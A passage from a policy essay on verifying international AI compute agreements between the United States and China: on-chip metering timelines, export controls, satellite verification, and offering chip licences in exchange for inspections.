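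According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the tools that a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips and proof of what a training run did, are also the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, so work begun in 2026 might finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to become too dispersed to impose such tools between 2032 and 2036. He also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. On this timetable, controls that push China towards self-sufficiency a few years sooner could leave no time to put the tools in place.

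An agreement would still be possible after that, but it would need China's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate arms industries, yet in the early 1970s they agreed on limits that each could check with satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can also see large data centres, and China has few factories that can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few sites to visit.

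Counting chips would not show what they were for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that checking which is which would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable.

The present controls give China little reason to accept inspections, because there are no agreed conditions for lifting the controls. Belfield's proposal would at least offer China a way to get more chips. Washington could make a similar offer without waiting for a treaty, for example by licensing a fixed number of chips for data centres that admit inspectors. Such an offer might also weaken the motive for preventive attack, since Copeland's theory implies that a state is less dangerous when it expects trade to improve. The offer would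 be most valuable to Beijing now, while Chinese developers are short of chips.
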